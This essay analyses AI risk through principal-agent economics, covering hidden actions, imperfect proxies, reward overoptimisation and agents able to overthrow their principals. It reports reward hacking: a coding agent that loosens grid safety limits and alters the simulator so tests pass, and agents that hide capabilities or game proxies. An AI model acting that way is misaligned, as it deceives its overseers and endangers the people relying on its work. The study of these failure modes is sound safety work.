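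In an example that the economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson, a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking that the only way is to capture and store the gas. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, so the principal may end up rewarding the agent for using it. Garrett thought that economists might have neglected such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately, and he warned against taking their neglect as evidence that the cases can't happen.

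Carlier and Davidson doubt that models in which the principal is unaware of some actions would help. An economist who builds such a model assumes that a harmful action exists and that the principal has missed it, and the result follows immediately from those assumptions. People disagree about whether principals will miss such actions in the first place. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, thinks that simple terms in a system's objective would prevent harmful behaviour, but he could not use a model of contracts to check whether his terms cover every harmful action.

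One broader difficulty Carlier and Davidson raise is that economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than her agent. After what they call extensive searching, and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's, and in one of those either party's rationality can be limited. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that the questions in his field have usually called for a limited agent, such as a consumer who makes mistakes when dealing with a sophisticated firm. Carlier and Davidson don't describe how they searched, so they may have missed some papers, but they are unlikely to have missed a large literature.

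The other difficulty is that small changes in a model's assumptions can change its conclusion, so modest rents in one setting are weak evidence of modest rents in another. Carlier and Davidson quote the textbook *Contract Theory* as saying that economists have obtained very few general results about the best contract when actions are hidden. Carlier and Davidson give less weight to Stuart Armstrong's objection that the models assume contracts can be enforced.

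### Burden of proof and missing models

Hanson complained that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his position. He had said that those who expect a radical difference bear the burden of argument, not that the literature was strong evidence against one. He also dismissed the point about brittleness as generic, since critics can say of any theory that its assumptions are unproven and that its conclusions depend on them.

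He replied to the point about unawareness that principals in real life often fail to think of things. If this caused a large share of ordinary agency problems, he argued, economists would have had every reason to model it. He concluded that either unawareness of what an AI can do differs greatly in kind or scale from ordinary unawareness, or good models of it would be a real contribution to economics, and the people who say such models matter should build them. He didn't mind that the models' conclusions would be obvious, because supply and demand is a useful model with fairly obvious conclusions.

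The defenders of the original post conceded that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario needs unawareness on a far larger scale than usual, and that this counts somewhat against it. But they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence. The disagreement is now largely about how suddenly AI capabilities will grow, which contract theorists cannot predict.

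Hanson also claimed that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents exist and don't show huge extra rents. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked him which models he meant. Hanson sent a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent" and, when Dai pressed him, another search and three papers. Dai answered that in all three papers, either the agent was the limited party or both sides were equally limited. He had also looked through the five review papers cited in Hanson's post and found no such model. Of Hanson's claims, this one bears most directly on superhuman agents, but it carries little weight without an example.

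I would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that better judgment alone makes an agent worse for its principal, because that claim contradicts a fairly robust result. But the standard models assume there are no actions that the principal hasn't thought of, so the modest losses in those models don't place the burden on either side when the worry is about such actions.

### More competent advisers can be less useful

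Hanson's statement that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more problematic is too strong even for human agents. In the model in *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024), a leader who depends on an expert adviser, such as a government agency, can be better off if the adviser is less competent.

The leader wants policy to match the state of the world, *w*, which averages zero, the status quo. The more conservative adviser wants policy to move only part of the way, to (1 − *c*)*w*, where *c* lies between 0 and 1. She has noisy evidence about *w*, which she can reveal or withhold but cannot falsify, and she gets a reward, Ψ, for revealing it.

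Let *m* be the best estimate of *w* given her evidence. If she reveals the evidence, the leader sets policy at *m*, which is too far for her by *cm*. If she keeps quiet, policy stays at zero, which falls short of what she wants by (1 − *c*)*m*. With squared losses, she reveals the evidence when

(2*c* − 1)*m*² < Ψ.

An adviser with *c* of one half or less always reveals what she knows, so the leader should want her to be as competent as possible. A more conservative adviser hides any evidence that would move policy a long way. The leader trusts good evidence more and acts on it more boldly, so such an adviser more often has evidence she would rather hide if she is competent.

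When the reward is small, a less competent adviser can reduce the leader's expected loss about twice as much as a more competent one. In one example, the adviser is fully conservative (*c* = 1), the reward is Ψ = 0.1, and the state of the world has variance 1, so the leader's expected loss without advice is 1. If the noise in the adviser's evidence has variance 10, she reveals the evidence about 71% of the time, and the loss falls to 0.980. If she is far more competent and the noise has variance 0.25, she reveals it only about 28% of the time, and the loss falls to 0.991. Both reductions are small. If the reward is raised to 5, the more competent adviser helps more, reducing the loss to 0.28, compared with 0.91 for the less competent one.

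Denisenko and colleagues also consider a rule that forces advisers to disclose what they know. The rule works if the adviser already has the information. But if advisers can choose whether to look for information, the rule gives competent advisers a reason not to look, so the leader should impose it only on relatively incompetent advisers.

Their main result depends on the adviser and the leader disagreeing more as the world moves away from the status quo. If the bias were constant, like the *b* in the delegation model above, a more competent adviser would reveal more, not less. The leader is also never worse off with an adviser than without one.

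Denisenko and colleagues review several earlier models in which an agent's competence can harm the principal in other ways. In one from 1993, an uninformed agent may work harder than a well-informed one. In another from 2013, improving one expert on a panel can make the decision-maker worse off because of how the other experts respond. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study rulers who value loyalty over competence. These lines of work all began before Hanson's post. None of them predicts anything like the catastrophe he was arguing against, but they show that "smarter is no worse" holds only under certain conditions.

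### When the principal does not know what the agent can do

Economists still tend to model the agent as the party with limitations, even when they have AI in mind. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025), the agent may choose actions that are somewhat worse for itself than its best option. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal knows how the environment works and the agent has a mistaken model of it. These assumptions suit an AI system that makes more mistakes than its user, but a superhuman system would make fewer.

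In a few recent papers, the principal is the one who is unaware of some possibilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs a supplier might have. Before she draws up a menu of contracts, the supplier can tell her about the possibilities she has missed. If she has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost supplier tells her, because otherwise she would offer them no contract worth accepting. If she has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her. An unusually efficient supplier gains if she keeps thinking the work is expensive, and the others would look worse by comparison if she knew. The buyer therefore learns that agents may be less capable than she imagined, but not that they may be more capable.

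Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, work out how much an agent can gain from such silence. The agent chooses which of its possible actions to reveal to the principal, who designs the best contract for those actions without suspecting that there are others. For instance, a software developer might hide a faster way of working while the client is planning the project.

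Suppose a job is worth $100 to the principal and costs the agent $40. If the principal knew this and could tell from the result whether the agent had done the job, she would pay $40 and keep the $60 surplus. If she cannot check costs, the agent can convince her that the only options are doing nothing and doing the job at a cost of $100. She then pays $100 and gains nothing, and the agent keeps the $60. (She is indifferent about hiring at that price, and Deng and Li assume that she hires. If the agent claimed a cost of $99, she would gain $1 by hiring.) Deng and Li prove that an agent can always capture the entire surplus in this way when costs are unverifiable.

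If this agent previously needed to spend $90 and now needs to spend only $40, its gain rises from $10 to $60 while the principal's stays at zero, so the agent gets all the benefit of its greater capability. Christiano's later concern about accumulated wealth could apply here, at least for an AI system that can keep what it gains.

The principal does better if she can verify costs, because the agent must then actually incur whatever cost it claims. Even so, Deng and Li prove that the agent can secure at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of the largest possible surplus. The principal never gains from the concealment and can lose nearly everything she would otherwise have earned. She doesn't end up worse off than if she had hired nobody, because the agent has to avoid suspicion by delivering the results she expects.

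Agents can also hide options to get more freedom. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) models a principal who gives her agent a list of permitted actions. The agent always wants a somewhat higher action than she does, so she sets an upper limit. The paper finds that, under some conditions, the agent does best by concealing moderate options close to that limit, so that she has to choose between setting a low limit and permitting an extreme option.

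In the delegation model, suppose the agent has a bias of 0.1 and judges perfectly. A principal who knew all the options would allow any decision up to 0.9, and her expected loss would be 0.0087. If the agent keeps her unaware of everything between 0.82 and 0.97, stopping at 0.82 would waste too much of what the agent knows, so she does better to allow 0.97 as well. Her loss rises to 0.0093, which is still lower than the 0.01 she would lose with no limit and far lower than what she would lose by deciding alone.

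There is some evidence that advisers behave this way. Auster and Pavoni report a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors in which the less knowledgeable investors said they had been offered fewer products and saw those products as more extreme. This evidence is only suggestive, because it relies on the investors' own accounts and an adviser might have honest reasons to offer a beginner fewer products.

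In these models, the principal's losses are limited because the agent must either produce the expected results or stay within a list of approved actions. Without such a restriction, Garrett's example applies. Suppose a principal pays $50 for a result worth $100 to her, and the agent cares only about its own profit. The agent knows a method that costs it $30. A more capable agent with the same goal also knows one that costs $10 and does $1,000 of damage that the contract doesn't mention. The first agent leaves her $50 better off, and the second leaves her $950 worse off. Both agents are equally good at choosing among the methods they know, so the only difference between them is that the second knows one more method.

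Auster and Pavoni point out that a principal can avoid this danger by listing what is permitted rather than only what is forbidden. They also suggest a compromise in which the agent can later propose something new for the principal to accept or refuse. Under some conditions this benefits both sides, though it also encourages the agent to hold options back at first. A list of approved suppliers is practical for a purchasing manager, but people often hire an expert to find options they could not have listed themselves. They then have to judge the expert's proposals without fully understanding them.

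## When does more capability turn a small difference in goals into a large loss?

A principal who cannot list every permitted action can pay for results instead, but only for results she can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how this affects the rest of the agent's work. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, but critics expect teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and would rather pay a fixed wage.

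The critics are right in one version of the model. A homeowner hires a builder who divides his attention between finishing on time, which she can measure, and things like courtesy and care over detail, which she can't. If he neglects the things she can't measure entirely, the job is worthless to her. For a fixed wage, he is happy to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows her wishes. Once she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour on the schedule pays more than an hour on detail, so he puts all his hours into the schedule. She therefore does best to offer no bonus at all. The builder's skill makes no difference, because a bonus leads any builder to neglect detail completely.

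This result holds only when the two kinds of work compete for the same attention. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus for test scores can improve both.

Employers often keep incentives weak where they measure the work badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant lowers the value of his own business, so the chain doesn't need to weaken his sales incentive to prevent neglect. This pattern fits the theory, although franchisees and salaried managers may differ in other ways.

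### Capability as a multiplier

The builder either neglects the unmeasured work or doesn't. To see how the size of the loss changes with capability, we need a model in which the distortion can be larger or smaller, such as the one in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001). The agent chooses amounts of two activities, **a** = (*a*₁, *a*₂). Their value to the principal is **f**·**a** = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, but she can only measure **g**·**a** = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. She pays the agent a bonus *b* for each unit of the measure.

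Gibbons holds the agent's ability constant. We can add capability, *k*, by setting the agent's cost of effort at |**a**|²/(2*k*), so that an agent with twice the capability does the same work at half the cost. The agent maximises *b* **g**·**a** − |**a**|²/(2*k*), which gives

**a** = *kb***g**.

The total surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is then

*k*(*b* **f**·**g** − *b*²|**g**|²/2).

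Capability multiplies the whole expression, so it scales the surplus proportionally without changing its sign. A more capable agent creates more surplus if the bracket is positive and destroys more if it is negative. A principal who can choose the bonus *b* does best with *b* = **f**·**g**/|**g**|², and she never has to accept a negative surplus because she can set *b* to zero.

Suppose a bank's salesperson can look for customers who need an account, or give honest advice, which talks some customers out of buying. Both are worth 1 per unit to the bank, so **f** = (1, 1). The bank counts sales, so **g** = (1, −0.5). A negative amount of advice means misleading people. The best bonus is 0.4, which gives a surplus of 0.1*k*, a tenth of what a perfect measure would give. If the bank keeps the bonus at 1, the salesperson does work worth 0.5*k* at a cost of 0.625*k*. The surplus is then −0.125*k*,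 so the more capable she is, the more the bank would gain by scrapping the bonus.

Gibbons argues that a good measure leads the agent to do valuable things, which is different from correlating with value. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the economy, yet a manager who earns a bonus on this year's earnings may neglect the long term. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) distinguishes how far a measure distorts the agent's choices from how much risk it involves. Past correlation is therefore weak evidence of how a measure will perform once an agent works to increase it.

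The proportional result also assumes that the agent improves equally at everything. Let *k*₁ be the salesperson's capability at finding customers and *k*₂ her capability at advising or misleading them. With the bonus at 0.4, the surplus is

0.32*k*₁ − 0.22*k*₂.

The bonus starts to lose the bank money once *k*₂ is about one and a half times *k*₁. A salesperson who improves mainly at misleading people can therefore make a profitable bonus unprofitable while her goals stay exactly the same. The bank could respond by cutting the bonus, and would do best to pay none if *k*₂ reached twice *k*₁, but it has to notice the change first. Gibbons recounts that mechanics at Sears, the American retailer, earned a commission on the repairs customers authorised, and misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the commission in 1992, when Californian officials were already preparing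 to close its repair business across the state.

An employer can also offset a bad measure by hiring someone whose goals differ from its own. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) argues that firms do best to choose managers who care unusually strongly about the goals that firms measure badly, because firms can then safely offer strong bonuses for the others. Suppose the salesperson gets satisfaction worth 1.5 from each unit of honest advice, which is worth only 1 to the bank. With a bonus of 1, she does *k* units of each activity, as the bank would choose. The difference in goals benefits the bank in this case, and the benefit grows with her capability.

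Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask result to AI, but weakening the bonus doesn't carry over directly as a remedy. If a system looks for the behaviour with the highest reward, multiplying every reward by 0.4 doesn't change which behaviour that is. The designer needs some other way to limit how hard the system optimizes.

### How the sign can flip

In Gibbons's model, each unit of lost advice harms the bank equally. But most things people care about matter more as they run out, so losing the last tenth of one's income or sleep is far worse than losing the first.

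*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. A person's utility rises with each of *L* features of the world, but resources are limited, so nobody can increase every feature indefinitely. She gives a robot a proxy for her utility that includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

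The main condition of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states of the world that provide at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring the person down to that level or below, provided a neglected feature can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, the robot could maximise some incomplete proxy without this happening.

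The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states that give the person at least a certain utility. Slightly reducing the neglected feature frees resources to increase a rewarded one, which raises the proxy score. The feasible state that maximizes the robot's proxy score must therefore give the person less than that utility.

Diminishing returns are often enough to satisfy the condition. For example, it holds if each feature contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit of another unit relative to its resource cost shrinks towards zero.

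A two-good example shows the effect of capability. The principal starts with 5 units of one good and 15 of another, and her utility is the sum of their logarithms. The agent cares only about the first good and moves *t* units from the second to the first, so her utility is

ln(5 + *t*) + ln(15 − *t*).

The agent's capability sets how far it can go.

| Units shifted, *t* | Rewarded good | Neglected good | Principal's utility |
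|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 4.32 |
| 14 | 19 | 1 | 2.94 |
| 14.99 | 19.99 | 0.01 | −1.61 |

A weak agent helps the principal, because she started with too little of the first good. An agent that can shift twice as much leaves her no better or worse off than at the start. An agent that shifts 14.99 units does only 7% more work than one that shifts 14, but the loss compared with the start is more than four times as large. The agent's goal is the same in every row, and someone who had tested only agents that could shift up to 5 units would have concluded that more capable agents are better.

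The theorem applies to an agent of any ability that optimises for long enough, so a slow and clumsy agent with unlimited time would do just as much damage as a capable one. To draw a conclusion about capability, we have to assume that a more capable agent optimises further before it runs out of time, resources or strategies. That seems reasonable for many tasks, but it isn't part of the proof.

### Which assumptions do the work

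A large loss requires that the neglected good can fall very low and that running out of it would be ruinous. If a law or a physical limit preserved at least 5 units of it, the principal's utility could never fall below its starting value of 4.32. If her utility were the sum of square roots instead of logarithms, it would start at 6.11 and fall only to 4.47 when the neglected good ran out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration has a limit of this sort. They describe a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and quality. Suppose these two start at 2 and the others at about 6.8. Utility starts at 17.6, rises to 20 when all four features reach 5, and falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being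 reach zero. The users end up worse off than they began, but by less than a fifth. Utility falls no further because a negative amount of well-being, once squared, uses up resources just as a positive amount does. The theorem requires a constraint that rises with every feature, which this one does only for positive amounts.

The loss also depends on whether the proxy leaves a good out of the reward or gives it too little weight. In the table below, *x* is the amount of the rewarded good and *y* is the amount of the other good, and the agent is capable enough to reach the point it most prefers.

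| What the agent maximises | Units shifted | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ln *x* + ln *y* (her own utility) | 5 | 4.61 |
| ln *x* + 0.5 ln *y* | 8.3 | 4.49 |
| ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* | 13.2 | 3.50 |
| ln *x* + 0.01 ln *y* | 14.8 | 1.37 |
| *x* + 0.9*y* | 15 | falls without limit |
| *x* | 15 | falls without limit |

An agent that gives the second good half its proper weight leaves the principal better off than she started, and making it more capable does no further harm, because it doesn't want to go past 8.3. The agent in the fifth row values *y* at 90% of *x*, which is much closer to the proper weight, but it doesn't account for diminishing returns, so it trades away the last unit of *y* as readily as the first. Whether a difference in goals is small therefore depends less on how close the weights are than on whether the agent, like the principal, stops wanting to trade when one good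 becomes scarce.

The theorem assumes that the principal never corrects the agent along the way. Suppose instead that she checks the results once a week and stops the agent if her utility has fallen since the last check. An agent that shifts 2 units a week reaches 8 before she stops it, leaving her utility at 4.51, still higher than at the start. An agent that shifts 14 units a week has lowered her utility to 2.94 by the first check. She might be able to reverse the shift, but some things, such as a customer's trust or an extinct species, are hard to restore at any price.

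Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can benefit from a robot that pursues a proxy for her goals if she regularly rewrites the proxy. Each time, she makes it cover the features she currently cares about most, measured by benefit per unit of resources. Each round improves her position until the next most important feature matters as much to her as those in the proxy. The guarantee requires that the robot not waste resources, because a robot that destroyed a neglected good for a tiny gain elsewhere would do harm immediately. It also requires that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with anyone's ability to change its proxy.

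They also consider a robot that leaves every neglected feature exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot would have to protect features that nobody has told it about. It also could do nothing in the two-good example, since it can produce one good only by taking from the other.

Large gains in output postpone the loss. Suppose that each unit the agent takes from the neglected good becomes ten units of the rewarded one. The principal is then better off than at the start until *t* reaches 14.5, rather than 10, and at *t* = 10 her utility is 6.26. But her utility still falls without limit as the neglected good runs out. The extra output prevents this only if she can spend some of it restoring what she has lost. This may partly explain why life has generally improved since the industrial revolution despite the spread of crude proxies, as Ben Garfinkel has observed.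 For example, factories polluted cities, but as cities grew richer they could afford to clean the air.

### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Designers might hope to avoid the problem by putting more of what people want into the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out how much more is needed. They study objectives based only on outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, rather than on the agent's actions, as when a system learns to imitate a person. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because they let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

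Marklund and colleagues observe that incompetence is often safe. A robot with random settings falls over, and the world stays about as good as it was. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably be terrible for people. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the designer's wishes that the reward must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

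information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *q*).

*V* is the threshold, and *q* is roughly what the designer gets when the agent maximises a goal unrelated to hers. The function *D* measures how far apart the two are:

*D*(*V* ‖ *q*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*)).

*p* is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. Dividing by *p* accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes are possible. If only one outcome in a million is possible, she needs to describe about a million good outcomes to be fairly confident that the agent can reach one.

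The size of the minimum depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With a threshold of 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, fully describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

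The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a slightly different blackout. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and an agent that understands one member of a group understands them all. They argue that this hardly helps, because a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. But that follows only if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If a group instead has a million members, each independently possible with a chance of one in a million, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, and 1/*p* drops from a million to about 1.6. The theorem formalises the worry that nobody can list every bad outcome, but it is not good evidence that a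 designer would need to list them all.

Their example of a coding agent for an electricity company is easier to assess. The company rewards the agent for reducing the number of outages and for passing simulation tests of the grid's safety. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading passes a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, even though the grid is now at risk of a disastrous blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because the company would reject its code. The company could forbid this trick after discovering it, but there might be many others.

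They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless starting policy. When λ is small the agent stays close to that policy, and when λ is large the penalty hardly matters. Under a mild condition, even a reward that contains very little information can produce better results than doing without the agent, provided that λ is low enough and the designer chooses the reward well. λ plays the same role as the size of the bonus in Gibbons's model, and the principal's results follow the same pattern as in the two-good example, where some optimisation is better than none but too much is ruinous. The proof establishes that a suitable λ exists but doesn't give a developer a way to find it.

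### Experiments with imperfect proxies

Developers already use both methods that Marklund and colleagues recommend for limiting optimisation. They penalise a language model for moving too far from its version before reward training, and they stop training early.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one AI model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller models to predict its verdicts. They then optimised a language model's answers against those predictions. The predicted score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in judge rose at first and later fell, as utility does in the two-good example. Better predictors delayed the fall. Using a larger language model made little difference to the amount of over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting model. In that setting, the harm came from how hard the system optimised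 and how poor the proxy was, not from the system's size.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied capability more directly, for example by changing model size and training length. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. In a simulation of cars joining a motorway, the designers wanted short journey times but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let a waiting car merge, but larger ones kept it stopped on the slip road indefinitely because merging would slow the other cars. In some cases behaviour changed abruptly as capability grew, so tests on weaker agents gave little warning.

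These systems were small by today's standards, and the researchers chose proxies they knew were flawed, so the results show that the sign can flip but not how often it does in practice. The more recent SpecBench results point in the other direction. Stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, perhaps because writing a working program had become their easiest way to pass. In the motorway simulation, however, the highest-scoring behaviour was incompatible with what the designers wanted, and an agent only had to be capable enough to find it. The effect of more capability on a fixed proxy therefore depends on which behaviour scores highest, and the designer may not know which one does until an agent finds it.

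### Delegating some decisions but not all

A principal with an imperfect agent can use it for some decisions and not others. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when she should delegate a decision, given her uncertainty about the agent's accuracy, values and reach.

A person should hand over every possible decision to an agent only under extremely demanding conditions. If the agent shares her values, she must totally trust its judgment, meaning that whenever she learned that the agent expected some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she would expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, she must expect that, after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would rank the available actions as it does. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its own beliefs and values, and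 for a sufficiently rich range of decisions. The conditions are so demanding because any disagreement about two actions, however slight, matters in some decision where those two are the only options.

The requirement weakens when she limits the range of decisions. Suppose she thinks rain is as likely as not, and her agent says 60% on days when it will rain and 40% on days when it won't. She believes its forecasts always point the right way but are far too cautious. On hearing 60%, she would be certain of rain and would pay $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, while the agent would refuse. Despite this disagreement, she never loses by letting the agent decide on bets about rain, compared with deciding without its forecast. It makes the same choice she would when the price is below 40 cents or above 60 cents, and a better one when the price is in between.

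In another of their examples, as in the simple model of a biased but accurate adviser, better judgment makes the same misalignment easier to tolerate. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't contain, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, and she doesn't know which. If she lets him decide, she gets 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision. With the same clue and no bias, he would get her 2.33. If Bob has the same bias but can see inside the box before deciding, she gets at least 3.17, and delegation is clearly worthwhile.

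Reach, by contrast, changes which decisions come up. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable system may have options people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or may face situations people never would, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The principal therefore has to compare how she would do on her own set of problems with how the agent would do on a different set.

In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice has access to three boxes, one of which comes up at random, and earns 0.67 on average by opening only those worth opening. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, and earns 1.9 on average. Even if he charged her 1 for his help, which would be an ordinary conflict of interest, she would gain by hiring him. Herrmann and colleagues note that she might even gain from an agent who wanted to hurt her, if the worst he could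 do was better for her than the best she could do alone.

But greater reach can also give Bob access to a box that harms Alice. Suppose he can now open a sixth box, as likely to come up as each of the others, which pays him a little and costs Alice 50. He opens it when it comes up, because of the same conflict of interest that made him charge a fee, and her average result falls from 1.9 to −6.75 before his fee. Herrmann and colleagues allow Alice to be uncertain about Bob's reach, but she still can't assign a probability to a box she hasn't thought of.

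Alice could instead learn from experience by giving Bob some jobs, keeping others, and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice in preliminary simulations, but they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If a box that lost Alice 5,000 came up once in a thousand jobs, hiring Bob would lose her about 3 per job on average, but she would most likely see several hundred good results before the first bad one.

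## What happens when an agent is strong enough to replace its principal?

Alice can stop hiring Bob once she has seen enough bad results, because opening boxes gives him no power over her. Likewise, in most models of delegation the agent may shirk, cheat or choose badly, but the principal keeps the authority to hire, pay and dismiss. A smaller group of models covers agents who may be able to take that authority away, such as a king's chief minister or the commander of an army.

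### A minister who can judge the odds

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) tries to explain why dictators so often employ mediocre people. In its model, a ruler hires a vizier, or chief minister, and an enemy who may be strong or weak then tries to win the vizier over. The vizier has some evidence of the enemy's strength, and a more competent vizier judges it more reliably. A strong enemy overthrows the ruler only if the vizier defects. A weak enemy fails either way, and the ruler then punishes the vizier if he defected.

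Competence in this model means only accuracy. A more competent vizier is less likely to join a plot that fails, but he has no more soldiers or tricks than a less competent one. Because he runs less risk of backing a failed plot, a smaller bribe is enough to buy his treason.

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper. Suppose that staying loyal is worth 1 to the vizier, that failed treason costs him 5, and that the enemy is strong with probability 0.3. The enemy promises a bribe *B*, which it can pay only if it wins. A vizier who knows nothing more than these odds will defect if

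0.3*B* − 0.7 × 5 > 1, so *B* > 15.

A vizier who knows that the enemy is strong runs no risk by defecting, so he will defect for any bribe above 1. Between these extremes, suppose he judges the enemy's strength correctly with probability *q*. When he thinks the enemy is strong, Bayes' rule gives the chance that he is right, and he will defect for any bribe above 1 + 14(1 − *q*)/*q*.

| How often the vizier judges correctly | Smallest bribe that tempts him when the enemy looks strong |
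|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 15 |
| 70% | 7 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1 |

If the enemy can pay 5, a vizier who is right less than about 78% of the time stays loyal and the ruler is safe. A slightly more accurate vizier defects whenever the enemy looks strong, and the ruler's chance of falling jumps from zero to about 23%. With a perfectly accurate vizier, it is 30%. The vizier wants the same things throughout, so in this case greater accuracy sharply increases the harm from a fixed misalignment.

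A dictator could pay her vizier more to stay loyal, but a vizier with good judgment is expensive. If an enemy can offer 20, she would have to pay an uninformed vizier 2.5 and one with perfect judgment 20. Egorov and Sonin add that a dictator's promises of reward are hard to trust, because she has little reason to pay once the danger has passed.

Threats work even less well. The ruler can punish traitors only if he survives, so only those whose plot fails are punished. Raising the penalty for failed treason from 5 to 500 raises the bribe that tempts an uninformed vizier from 15 to 1,170. A vizier who can judge perfectly which plots will succeed still defects for anything above 1, because he never joins a plot that will fail.

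Egorov and Sonin find that weak rulers are the likeliest to sacrifice competence. In the illustration, suppose the throne is worth 100 to the ruler and the enemy can pay 10. An uninformed vizier stays loyal at that price, while a perfect judge betrays her whenever the enemy is strong. If that happens 30% of the time, his good judgement has to be worth at least 30 to her in other ways to justify hiring him. A secure ruler, whose enemies are strong only 5% of the time, needs it to be worth only 5. (With these numbers the argument stops working for a ruler in desperate trouble. If the enemy is strong 60% of the time, even an uninformed vizier will defect for a bribe above 5, and hiring a fool no longer protects her.)

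They also suggest that one reason democracies tend to have more talented people in government is that a dictator can't commit to sparing the lives of people who plotted against her and failed. In the illustration, harsh punishment makes an uncertain vizier far more loyal but has no effect on the loyalty of a well-informed one. The harsher the punishment, the more loyalty the ruler gives up by hiring talent, which could favour mediocrity.

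*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the two economists, calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) bases its explanation more on a subordinate's alternatives. A subordinate chooses how much loyalty to show, and his choice affects the dictator's chance of survival. An incompetent crony often has no future under the next ruler, so he has good reason to keep the current one in power.

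### An army strong enough to protect the ruler

Egorov and Sonin's vizier can only betray the ruler to someone else, but a general may be able to take her place. An army able to protect a government is also able to overthrow it, an old worry that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual statement of it overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. For example, the officers who overthrew Mali's president in March 2012 still faced the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting.

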